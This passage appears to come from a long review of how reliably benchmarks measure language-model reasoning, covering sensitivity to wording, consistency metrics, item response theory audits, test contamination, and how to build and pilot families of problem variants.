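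Paraphrasing affected scores much less. Most models scored within two points of their original results, and several open-weight models improved slightly. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5 points. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write the paraphrases and suggest that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

Models also differ in which features are radical. Blank lines are radical for Qwen3-32B and incidental for GPT-5, and turning an inequality around seems to affect Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not GPT-4o. A change that hurts models may hurt people too, so its effect on people needs checking as well. In the LINGOLY-TOO trial, respelling words also lowered human novices' scores somewhat. A researcher who calls a feature incidental has to say for whom it is incidental and test it on them.

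These results are also limited because the models answered with little or no reasoning. For the open-weight models, the researchers took the answer option with the highest probability, without any written reasoning. Claude had to reply with a single letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. People who had to answer at a glance might also be more sensitive to presentation. But when Claude could reason step by step, its average loss on the three most damaging changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, so this limit matters less than one might expect.

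### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from these changes. For each model, they drew up a table with a row for every question and a column for every version, and entered 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance of the entries then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{between versions of one question}}$$

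Here Y is the entry, D is the question and P is the version. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

This doesn't mean that half of a model's score is due to wording. Models lost between 1 and 4 points on average across all the changes. Suppose a model always solves a quarter of the questions, never solves another quarter, and solves the rest in half of their versions, with its failures spread evenly across the kinds of version. Its accuracy is 50 percent on every kind, so none is harder than another, yet half of the variance is between versions of the same question.

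Guessing can produce the same pattern. A model that can't solve a multiple-choice question still has to pick an option, and a small change in wording can change its pick. It will then be right on some versions and wrong on others, even though it can't solve any of them. This may explain why more than half of the variance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came from the wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models have become about equally competent on such benchmarks, but that seems less likely for a test this hard and models this small.

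The changes also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. That figure includes swaps between two neighbours with nearly equal scores, and one such swap would leave a rank correlation of 0.94. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the ranking more, with average rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.73.

Jo and Wilson explain why averaging over several wordings may not solve the problem. They add a term for phrasing to the usual equation for a test score, so a model's result on an item is the sum of its true level, a shift due to the phrasing, and random error. If the shifts average to zero over all the ways people would naturally phrase the question, a researcher can recover the true level by testing many phrasings. But a benchmark's items usually have one phrasing each, all from the same few writers, and its variants often come from a single language model.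 The originals and the variants can then each have a shift that doesn't average out, and the variant gap includes the difference between the two shifts.

### Why consistency scores mislead

Many researchers measure sensitivity to wording by counting the problems on which a model gives the same answer, or the right answer, for every wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and in five paraphrases. In 15 to 30 percent of cases, a model chose at least two different answers.

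Ordinary errors can account for much of the inconsistency in these figures. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of all questions correctly and its errors fall at random, regardless of wording. It gets all six versions of a problem right 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). A model with 97 percent accuracy and equally random errors does so 83 percent of the time (0.97⁶). A 7-point difference in accuracy therefore produces a 30-point difference in consistency.

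Thomas and Thomas found this effect in their own results. Their main test had 366 questions, each stating one of 50 theorems in its standard form or a reworded one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86 percent of the questions correctly and got every version right for 50 percent of the theorems. DeepSeek V3 scored 96.4 and 82 percent. To find out how much of the 32-point difference in consistency, the second measure, came from accuracy alone, they randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the questions 10,000 times and recalculated the scores. The shuffled consistency scores differed by 40 points between the models, more than the real ones did.

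The real consistency scores were also about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, because a model's errors cluster on particular theorems. Six errors on one theorem lower the consistency score less than six errors spread over six theorems. A theorem that is hard for a model tends to be hard in every wording, as one would expect if the wordings measured the same thing. The clustering is therefore evidence for a common ability, even though the raw scores had seemed to be evidence against it.

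To isolate the effect of wording, Thomas and Thomas took only the theorems a model had judged correctly in standard form and measured how often at least one rewording changed its answer, which they call the conditional inconsistency rate. Among the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly, rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on two (4.7 percent) and Claude Haiku's on 18 (41.9 percent). Random variation in the models' output doesn't explain this difference. When the researchers asked each question eight times, Haiku reliably got at least one rewording wrong on 35.4 percent of the theorems it had judged correctly in standard form. The other models ranged from 4 to about 18 percent, and with 50 theorems they couldn't distinguish most of these models from one another.

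This measure is better, but errors still add up, because each theorem has about six rewordings and a single error counts against it. If errors were independent, Haiku's 41.9 percent would correspond to errors on about 9 percent of rewordings, and DeepSeek's 4.7 percent to errors on about 1 percent. The questions also have only two possible answers, so a lucky guess on the standard form counts as knowledge. More accurate models still tended to have lower rates.

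All the original theorems were true, so Thomas and Thomas also wrote a false counterpart for each one, for example by dropping a condition, and reworded those too. Haiku wrongly accepted at least one rewording for 14.6 percent of the false statements it had first rejected, but wrongly rejected at least one rewording for 39.6 percent of the true theorems it had first accepted. It may tend to answer "false" when a statement looks unusual, which would be a different fault from losing track of the mathematics.

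GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and some were wrong. In 7 of the 15 that the researchers checked, it had turned a one-way claim into an "if and only if". The researchers therefore flag any rewording that at least six of the nine models get wrong after getting the standard form right. They applied a similar rule to MathCheck, a published maths benchmark, and found four wrong paraphrases in 129 groups. Without those four, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth. The rule is useful and easy to apply, but it can't distinguish a wrong paraphrase from a correct one that is hard for nearly all models. It will flag a correct rewording that is incidental for people but a radical for models in general, and only a person or a proof can show that the rewording is correct.

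### Few models and many relatives

Exam boards estimate difficulty from several hundred people who don't know one another. AI researchers seldom have as many models, and their models are neither a random sample nor independent. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmarks usually involve fewer test takers and far more items than human exams, and that the models' abilities often fall into clusters. The standard estimation methods were not designed for such data. An item's estimated difficulty also depends on which models happened to answer it, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out.

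One way to limit the problem of related models is to drop near-duplicates. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, most of them modified copies of a few families such as Llama and Qwen. They split the models into two halves, keeping all models uploaded by the same account in the same half. They used one half to find the questions that favoured particular families, and the other to see what difference those questions made.

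Zheng and Yang rescored the models on the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured particular model families. The overall ranking barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families whose scores were originally within one point of each other, 31 to 47 percent swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. With random halves of the same length and mix of questions, 11 to 25 percent swapped. On the fifth benchmark, the share was about the same for both kinds of half. Therefore, if two models with close scores swap places between originals and variants, that is weak evidence that the versions measure different abilities, since dropping some questions from a single benchmark can also reverse their order.

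They also looked for what the favouring questions had in common. Two language models labelled 250 matched pairs of questions on 13 features without knowing which question in each pair was suspect, and no feature reliably distinguished the suspect questions. Human experts might have done better, but the result suggests that an item writer can't expect to spot a radical for models by reading the question.

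### Which scores to trust as a measure of ability

DIF analysis compares solvers of equal ability, and the estimate of ability comes from the test itself. If a model has memorised some of the originals, that estimate is too high. Suppose a model can work out 73 percent of the originals and remembers the answers to a third of the rest, for a total of 82 percent. Matching by score on the originals pairs it with models that can work out 82 percent. On equally hard variants, it solves 73 percent and those models solve 82 percent, so the variants appear biased against it even though they are not.

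Matching on the variants avoids this but has another problem. In the Rasch model, success depends only on θ − b, ability minus difficulty. If every variant is harder by 0.5, the chance of success depends on θ − (b + 0.5), which equals (θ − 0.5) − b, so the scores fit equally well whether the variants are harder or the models are less able on variants. Anchor items solve this only if a researcher knows that they are equally hard in both sets. Dhar and colleagues chose theirs from the data, which is fine for finding individual problems that translate badly but removes any shift shared by the whole set. For variants, that shared shift is often what is in dispute. DIF analysis can therefore identify variants whose difficulty has shifted more than the others, but it can't decide by itself whether the average gap comes from difficulty or from memory.

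Performance may also depend on more than one ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American non-profit research institute Ai2, uses a statistical model in which each question can draw on several abilities. Fitting it to the answers of 100 AI models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension. The same method could show whether variants draw on an ability that their originals don't, such as long multiplication. However, the dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included, and two dimensions that are enough to describe 16 benchmarks may miss differences within a single benchmark. Zheng and Yang chose the number of dimensions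 by predictive accuracy and used between 8 and 128 for each benchmark.

BenchMIRT also shows why a high correlation between scores on originals and variants is weak evidence that they measure one ability. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks, correlate at 0.97 and 0.94 with the same general dimension. When models range from very weak to very strong, almost any two reasoning tests will rank them similarly. A stricter test is whether scores on variants agree with scores on originals as closely as scores on two halves of the originals agree with each other.

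### What item-level audits can find

Researchers can do some of this work without settling how many abilities there are. Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys in 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. More capable models are normally more likely to match the key, so for each question the researchers compared how well the data fitted that pattern and its opposite. Of the 200 questions that fitted the opposite pattern best, a panel of strong language models judged that 95 percent had a wrong key. The same check would suit templates, where one faulty formula can put the wrong answer on dozens of clones.

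Wrong answer keys are also useful for finding contamination, because a model that solves a problem should reach a different answer. One reward model, which developers use to score other models' answers, matched the wrong keys 78 percent of the time, while its peers averaged 38 percent. Land and Bikel think it had either seen the benchmark's data or been tuned too closely to it, but one can't tell which from the answers alone.

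In a larger audit, *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and reported significant and varied weaknesses in measurement quality. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead offers scales for difficulty and ability that don't depend on which models took the test.

All of these methods require data on which model answered which question correctly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about what a benchmark measures can't be checked properly without such data. The work on GSM-Symbolic supports this argument, since Długosz and colleagues could compare each original with its clones only because they had every answer.

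## What does a drop on variants show about reasoning and recall?

A model's results on every original and clone give the exact size of the variant gap, but they don't show what caused it. Four things can contribute. The model may have seen the originals in training and score higher on them as a result. The variants may require the same skill but be harder, as when Maya's 4 × 12 becomes 7 × 18. They may require another skill, such as ignoring the red pencils. The model may also do better on one set by chance, particularly if each family has only one original.

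In percentage points, the gap is the sum

$$\text{gap} = (m_O - m_V) + d + s + e$$

Here *m*<sub>O</sub> is what exposure to the originals adds to the score on the originals, and *m*<sub>V</sub> is what it adds to the score on the variants. The loss from extra difficulty is *d*, the loss from the other skill is *s*, and the effect of chance is *e*. Exposure appears twice because some of its benefit can carry over to the variants, as it did for the undergraduates who had practised on close variants.

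### Subtracting a clean model's gap

Some models can't have seen the originals, for instance because their developers finished training them before anyone published the benchmark. The gap of such a clean model consists only of difficulty, the other skill and chance. If a model suspected of having seen the originals loses just as much for those three reasons, subtracting the clean model's gap leaves the effect of exposure. Here is an invented example:

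| Model | Originals | Variants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Clean | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 4 |

Exposure would then explain 4 points of the suspect model's 10-point drop, and the other 6 would have occurred without it. The subtraction doesn't show how much of those 6 points comes from the variants being harder and how much from their requiring another skill. Separating the two would require further tests of the clean model, for example with a calculator.

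Comparing the two models doesn't remove chance entirely either. If the originals happen to have convenient numbers, both models benefit and the effect cancels out, but each model also makes random errors of its own. With 100 originals, these errors give the remaining 4 points a standard error of up to about 6 points. With 1,000 originals, it could still be nearly 2 points.

Subtracting the clean model's gap from the suspect model's assumes that the two gaps would have been equal without exposure. That is often false, because the same shift in difficulty can lower a strong model's score by 3 points and a weaker one's by 11. If the stronger model serves as the clean one, the subtraction wrongly attributes 8 points of the weaker model's drop to recall. A clean model that fails nearly every problem is useless for this comparison, which is why testing GPT-2 showed so little about GSM1k.

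*ConStat* (2024) describes a method that compares the suspect model with a set of reference models to find out how a model with a given score on one set of problems normally scores on another. A simple version of this method assumes a straight-line relationship between the two scores, but at least one of the paper's GSM8K comparisons doesn't follow a straight line.

The models may also have different weaknesses. An older model assumed to be clean may be particularly bad at long multiplication, or do worse on problems with blank lines that don't affect the suspect model. The older model may also have been trained on the original problems.

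The best way to measure the effect of leaked items is to train the same model twice, with and without them. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), researchers continued a model's training on general text mixed with 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and held back another 200. They trained a matched copy on the same text in the same order, without the questions. Using five random seeds, they measured the difference between each copy's results on the inserted and held-back questions, then subtracted the clean copy's difference from the contaminated copy's. They note that the model may have seen SQuAD before the experiment, so the method measures only the effect of the extra exposure.

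Developers rarely publish a twin model trained without the leaked test items. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) attempts to estimate a clean model's score from the contaminated model alone. This is hard because nobody knows at test time which items the model has seen. One of the paper's estimators gives more weight to items that the model probably hasn't memorised. At best it recovers the average score on the clean items, which differs from the clean model's score on the full test if the leaked items are easier or harder than the rest.

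### What a leak adds to the originals

Researchers can know which test items a model has seen by deliberately training it on them. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the test problems of GSM8K and MATH. They also trained it on 66,000 problems from their own benchmark, which uses programs to generate unlimited new problems for 44 tasks, such as sorting a list, continuing a sequence or solving the Tower of Hanoi. They then tested it on new problems from the same programs.

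| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K test problems | The same problems | 83.2% | 99.1% |
| MATH test problems | The same problems | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| BeyondBench problems | Fresh BeyondBench problems | 36.1% | 57.4% |

A leak can therefore raise a score by 45 points. But Srivastava and colleagues didn't test the trained model on altered GSM8K or MATH problems, so we don't know how much of that rise would show up as a drop on variants. On their own benchmark, the model gained 28 points on easy tasks, 38 on medium ones and 12 on hard ones. Stored answers can't explain these gains, because the test problems were new.

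Accidental leaks probably have a much weaker effect. In an experiment for *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), one version of a similar Qwen model was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The version trained on the benchmarks still failed 60 percent of the AIME problems. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test items, averaged 61.2 percent, so the extra ordinary training raised the average more than training on the test items did.

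A single copy of a test item in the training data is sometimes enough to raise a model's score on that item. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models from scratch on the same text, but added test items to one model's training data, each between 0 and 256 times. On three benchmarks of factual knowledge and everyday common sense, the contaminated models did better on items that appeared just once. Models trained on five times as much text memorised less from the same number of copies.

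### Altered versions of leaked items

A clean experiment on altered items needs puzzles that a program can change and solve again. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says, "We are both knights." Then Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," the roles are reversed. The paper's program makes changes like this one, replacing a statement or part of it and making sure that the solution changes.

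They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles at a time. On puzzles with three or five people, the models learned to solve most of the training set, and GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of it. Xie and colleagues then calculated a memorisation score, the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after a change:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

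Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after they change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Scores were around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people.

Like the consistency scores, this score reflects ordinary mistakes. A model that solves 80 percent of all puzzles and makes its errors at random gets 0.16. The better evidence for memory is therefore that scores were higher on puzzles from the training set than on unseen ones. Habits also raise the score. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, the models solved almost none of the puzzles. The researchers suggest this may reflect a general association between knights and honesty. This failure resembles the trouble models had when + meant multiplication, and it has little to do with remembering a particular puzzle.

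In *Hubble*, memory of an original made the variant harder. WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. For example, in "Rosa gave Ines her soup because she was hungry", "she" is Ines, but if "hungry" is changed to "full", "she" is Rosa. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair into the training data. The models did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, presumably because they mistook it for the one they had seen and gave that sentence's answer. In the formula above, *m*<sub>V</sub> is then negative, and the gap overstates how much the leak helped on the originals.

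More often, exposure to the originals seems to help on the variants. *LeakScale* (2026) added private information to each public task that a model couldn't work out from the task itself. It trained two copies of a model on opposite halves of the benchmark, so that each copy was the clean model for the half it hadn't seen. Exposure raised scores on the exact tasks in all four combinations of model and subject area, and on the reworded or restructured tasks in all eight comparisons. Since the models couldn't have worked out the private information, they were evidently recalling it, even when the tasks were rewritten.

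*CleanScore* (2026) trained a model on the public wording of 100 GSM8K problems, to imitate a leak. The model's accuracy on fresh versions of those problems, which it had not trained on, rose from 48.5 to 57.0 percent, even though the training lowered its accuracy in general by about nine points. With only 100 problems, some of the rise may be luck. The paper also warns against selecting problems by their results. Accuracy on the fresh versions rose by 40 points on the 25 problems that the model newly solved in the leaked wording, but a problem that became easier for any reason is more likely to be among those 25. The paper therefore compares all leaked problems with all unleaked ones. Leaking doesn't always produce the expected gain. In one experiment, the researchers had specified in advance that accuracy on the leaked wording should improve by at least 5 points more than on unleaked problems,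 and it improved by 22 points less.

Wei and colleagues accidentally trained models on variants of the items they had held back for testing. They had randomly chosen which items to insert into the training data from ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences that leave words out. Models trained without any inserted items solved almost none of the test, while the contaminated models solved more than half of even the held-back items. Many ELLie items turned out to share a first sentence and differ only in the question, so an inserted item leaked information about the held-back items that shared its first sentence.

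The variant gap can therefore be much smaller than the benefit of a leak. Suppose a leak adds 12 points on the originals and 8 on the variants, so that the suspect model scores 80 and 70 percent where a clean twin would score 68 and 62. The gaps are 10 and 6 points, as in the earlier example, and the difference between them is only 4 points, although the leak raised the benchmark score by 12. With a true twin, a researcher can measure the full 12 points by comparing the two models' scores on the originals. If the clean model is merely similar, a difference in those scores may be due to ability, so the comparison can't isolate the leak's full benefit.

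### Exposure and skill

Whether a leak also helps with unseen problems seems to depend on how much the problems have in common. In *Hubble*, the contaminated models did little or no better on unseen items, and did worse on those from WinoGrande. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained families of models that differed only in how strongly training pushed them to memorise. As this pressure increased, accuracy rose on 50 leaked questions from each benchmark but stayed about the same on 950 unseen ones. Many of these questions concern separate facts and everyday situations, so remembering one answer helps little with another.

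All knights-and-knaves puzzles, by contrast, can be solved by the same method, and memorisation and skill grew together. After GPT-4o mini had trained on 10,000 puzzles with eight people, seeing only the final answers, it solved 52 percent of unseen puzzles of that size. It had solved almost none before, and each puzzle has 256 possible answers, so this wasn't guessing. Llama 3 8B got better at unseen puzzles even when every training answer contained mistakes, so it wasn't reciting those answers. (GPT-4o mini did not improve under the same conditions.)

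The memorisation score can rise while a model becomes less dependent on memory. Suppose a model first solves 40 percent of the training puzzles but fails 80 percent of those when they are changed, and later solves 95 percent but fails half of those when they are changed. Its score rises from 0.32 to about 0.48, but the share of all puzzles it solves in both versions rises from 8 to about 48 percent. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 8B. A drop on variants is therefore compatible with a growing ability to reason.

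### Why no drop doesn't prove reasoning

A model that does equally well on originals and variants may have trained on both. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the later-stage training data of Ai2's open model Olmo 3 for texts with the same content as a test item but different wording. They found such texts for 76 percent of the test items in CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, and for every test item in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

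The same team trained models on rewritten items of this kind. Accuracy on held-out items from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 points in controlled experiments, and by 10 or 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. Performance on similar benchmarks mostly didn't improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. A model that has it could do well on both the originals and their clones while having learned little that applies beyond that benchmark.

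In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models only on rewritten problems, then tested them on the originals. They report significantly inflated accuracy but don't give figures. To detect such contamination, they propose sampling 50 answers to the same question and measuring how much the model's confidence in its least likely words varies between them. Given a random contaminated item and a random clean one, this method scores the contaminated item higher 67 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better than the alternatives in nearly every test, but it is too unreliable to establish that any particular item is clean.

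Wei and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Inserting paraphrases of MMLU questions into the training data didn't help their models answer the originals. But their models with that much training score about 25 to 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so they may have been too weak to connect a paraphrase with its original. Liang and colleagues also trained stronger models directly on the rewritten problems, a far more concentrated exposure than a few copies in billions of words of other text.

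In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues measured how sharply the output of eight code-writing models worsened when they slightly altered the prompt. The models were not very sensitive to the changes on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked. Djiré and colleagues take this to suggest real generalisation. Low sensitivity could also mean that the models had seen enough versions of the items, or that they gave much the same answer whatever the prompt contained. Djiré and colleagues are more careful about a large drop, which they say may be due to memorisation or to a gap in the model's knowledge.

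A model can also pass every clone by learning the template. It might have learned from many school problems like Maya's to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. This gives the right answer for pencils or limes and for any numbers. If Maya instead buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 2 *boxes*, she has 24 pencils left, but the model will answer 46.

### Recalling an answer, recalling a procedure and working one out

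"Recall" can mean repeating a stored answer or applying a stored procedure. Neither is the same as working out a procedure that the solver hasn't met. Maya's problem shows what to expect from each:

| What the model does | Original problem | New numbers | Maya gives away 2 boxes | An unfamiliar kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | Right | Wrong, perhaps still 30 | Wrong | Wrong |
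| Recalls the procedure | Right | Right, apart from slips | Wrong (46) | Wrong |
| Works out a procedure | Right | Right, apart from slips | Right | Sometimes right |

An isomorphic variant has, by definition, the same solution steps as the original problem. It can therefore expose a model that only recalls answers, but it can't distinguish a model that recalls the procedure from one that could have worked it out. Distinguishing them requires a non-isomorphic variant that changes the steps, as the hard edits in MATH-Perturb do.

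Much of the disagreement about contamination concerns the middle row. In one example by Liang and colleagues, five real numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 16, and the solver has to find the largest possible value of one of them, which is 16/5. In the rewritten version, the totals are 10 and 20. This is a special case in which all five numbers must equal 2, so there is nothing left to maximise. A model trained on the second version can't reuse the answer 2 on the first, but it can use the same method, an inequality that relates a sum to the sum of the squares.

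Liang and colleagues call the benefit from such training memorisation, since it lets the model perform as if it had seen the test item. Srivastava and colleagues count learning general strategies from similar problems as genuine learning, which their benchmark is designed to measure. The two teams could therefore agree on what the model had learned but disagree on whether its score was inflated.

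No sharp line separates recalling a procedure from working one out. A pupil who solves a new kind of problem usually combines methods that somebody taught them. But the AI systems that proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026 can't have recalled the proofs, because none existed. This is evidence about those systems, and it doesn't settle what a drop on variants of school problems means for another model.

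### What to count as reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues don't count reproducing familiar solution steps as genuine reasoning, even when the answer is correct. The best argument for their view is practical. People hope AI will solve problems nobody has written a solution for, and a model that depends on stored steps will fail at those, however well it does on school mathematics.

But if so, GSM-Symbolic is the wrong test, because the steps in its clones are as familiar as those in the originals. A drop there shows that a model applies known steps unreliably, and a model with no drop could still be copying them. The standard also excludes most of what pupils do in a mathematics exam, which we would normally call reasoning.

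Another view is that coping with surface changes is part of the ability. Xie and colleagues compare a model that memorises to a student who does well on practice problems but fails when one changes slightly, because the student never understood the principle. Users also phrase their questions differently, so a model's score across many wordings is more useful to them than its score on one published wording. On this view, a drop in score caused by a new name or a blank line is a real weakness, whether or not the model has seen the original problem, and there is no reason to subtract it.

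A drop on variants is convincing evidence of recall when people hardly notice the change, but not when the change makes the problem harder for people too, as the change from the Tower of Hanoi to Monster Change does.

People who don't count arithmetic slips as failures of reasoning would say that anyone who writes 37 × 48 − 589 has understood Maya's problem, even if they then get the answer wrong. A calculator can easily correct that kind of mistake. Phi-2's recovery when it could write programs is the kind of result they would expect.

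It is hard to decide which errors count as slips rather than failures of reasoning. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, a calculator raised GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication from 82.4 to 98.2 percent, but on the Tower of Hanoi only from 34.2 to 35.1 percent. When GPT-5 could write and run programs, it solved 78.4 percent of the Tower problems. It could evidently produce a working method but had trouble carrying it out through a long series of moves. Counting that as a slip would mean that many apparent failures of reasoning are slips too, while not counting it would require some other reason to excuse a forgotten carry in a multiplication.

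The suspect model's score depends on which of these views one takes. It solves 80 percent of the originals and 70 percent of the variants. Suppose that 4 of the clean model's 6 lost points come from arithmetic and 2 from wording. Someone who counts robustness as part of the ability would report 70 percent for the suspect model. Someone who excludes arithmetic slips would add back the 4 points and report 74 percent. Someone who ties reasoning to novelty would use neither figure and ask for problems whose solution steps the model can't have seen.

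## How should a family of variants be built and checked before its scores are used?

A researcher who starts from a finished set of variants can seldom find out why a model does worse on them than on the original problems. The model may have memorized the originals, or the variants may be harder, and the evidence to tell which mostly has to come from how the researcher built the set.

### From the ability to the template

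The researcher first has to name the ability the test should measure, because every later choice depends on it. For Maya's problem, that might be reading a short story and choosing the right operations. Long multiplication would then interfere with the measurement, so the numbers should stay small or the models should get a calculator. If the ability is instead getting everyday sums right however people phrase them, the test should include large numbers and odd phrasing.

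Next, the researcher lists the features that may vary and sorts them into radicals and incidentals, once for people and once for models. Blank lines are incidental for people but radical for some models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points on one task. If a feature isn't on the list, nobody will hold it constant or record it, so no later analysis can correct for it.

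*Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (Liu, Murch and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of such a list. In one family, someone drags an object over rough ground at constant speed, pulling at an angle. The setting can vary freely, from a backpack on asphalt to a dog's sled on ice, but the numbers must stay within limits. The unknown can be the mass, the force or the friction, but not the angle, because solving for it would take a different amount of calculation. The setting and the numbers also have to match, since a sled needs a realistic mass.

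The value ranges should include the original's values. The ranges for Sophie's toys did not, and every clone had a larger total than the original. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the GSM-Symbolic templates in 15 languages, with software that checks that each template reproduces its original when filled with the original values. Such a check has to compare every value with its allowed range, or Sophie's template would pass again.

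Even a sensible range of numbers can leave the original problem easier than its clones. Suppose that in each version Maya buys 3 to 6 boxes of 10 to 15 pencils and gives away 11 to 19. The original's numbers fall within these ranges, but its subtraction, 48 − 18, involves no borrowing, while a clone with 33 − 17 does. The researcher can require that no clone involves borrowing, or record which ones do.

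### Fresh baseline items

To separate the effect of the variation from the effects of exposure and convenient numbers, the researcher can generate several new items per family that keep the original's wording and number range. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the published originals, 76 percent of these fresh baseline items and 70 percent of variants with larger numbers. The larger numbers then account for 6 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 4 come from exposure, convenient numbers or luck. Those 4 points may understate the effect of exposure, because leaked originals can also help the model solve the fresh items.

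### Auditing the wording and the answer key

Enevoldsen and colleagues generated 20 versions of each problem and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They reviewed every template on which the model made a mistake and read its reasoning. One problem asked how much more likely someone is to roll a number above 3 than two even numbers in a row. The chances are 1/2 and 1/4, so the difference is 25 percentage points, but a solver could also reasonably answer with a ratio, so they reworded the problem to ask for percentage points. This review misses faults that don't cause a wrong answer, such as a variant that the old method solves by coincidence. It also can't catch an error that the model shares with the answer key, so a second program should compute the answers without reusing the template's formula.

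The original questions need checking too, because if a researcher repairs only the variants, part of the gap between the two sets of scores will reflect the repairs. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a set of 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had labelled invalid. Like Land and Bikel, they looked for questions on which weaker models do better than stronger ones. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84 percent of the questions this method flagged.

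When a language model writes the variants, the researcher should also measure what the model changed. Golsefid labels each rewritten problem by how much its text differs from the original, not by how much change the instructions specified. That measure counts characters, so it is a weak indicator of difficulty.

### A pilot with students and with models

Only a pilot can show whether the clones are equally hard. Liu and colleagues tried their physics problems on both students and language models. They had 666 problems in 29 banks, each a family of at least ten clones. They used 20 of the banks in three midterm exams for a class of more than 220 students, who each received a randomly drawn clone.

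The researchers tested whether the clones in each bank differed in difficulty by more than chance would explain. They found no such difference in 15 of the 20 banks, which they call homogeneous. The evidence is weak, because each clone had only about 5 to 20 answers. With so few answers, scores on equally hard clones would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points by chance alone, and the observed average was 15. The bank with the widest spread, 26 points, passed because its 242 students were divided among 48 clones. The students had also practised on the banks beforehand, which may have reduced some differences.

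Liu and colleagues then gave the problems from 20 banks to 17 open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Thirteen of these banks also had student results. Three of the 13 were uneven based on the students' answers, and four were uneven based on the models' answers, including two of those three. This overlap is weak evidence that models can identify uneven banks, because picking four of the 13 at random would catch at least two of the three about one time in five. One of the two false alarms was a bank whose essential information was in a figure that the models couldn't see.

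Within each bank, the correlation between the models' and the students' accuracy on the clones ranged from −0.37 to 0.54, and averaged about 0.11. The real agreement is probably better, because the noise in ten students' answers lowers the measured correlation.

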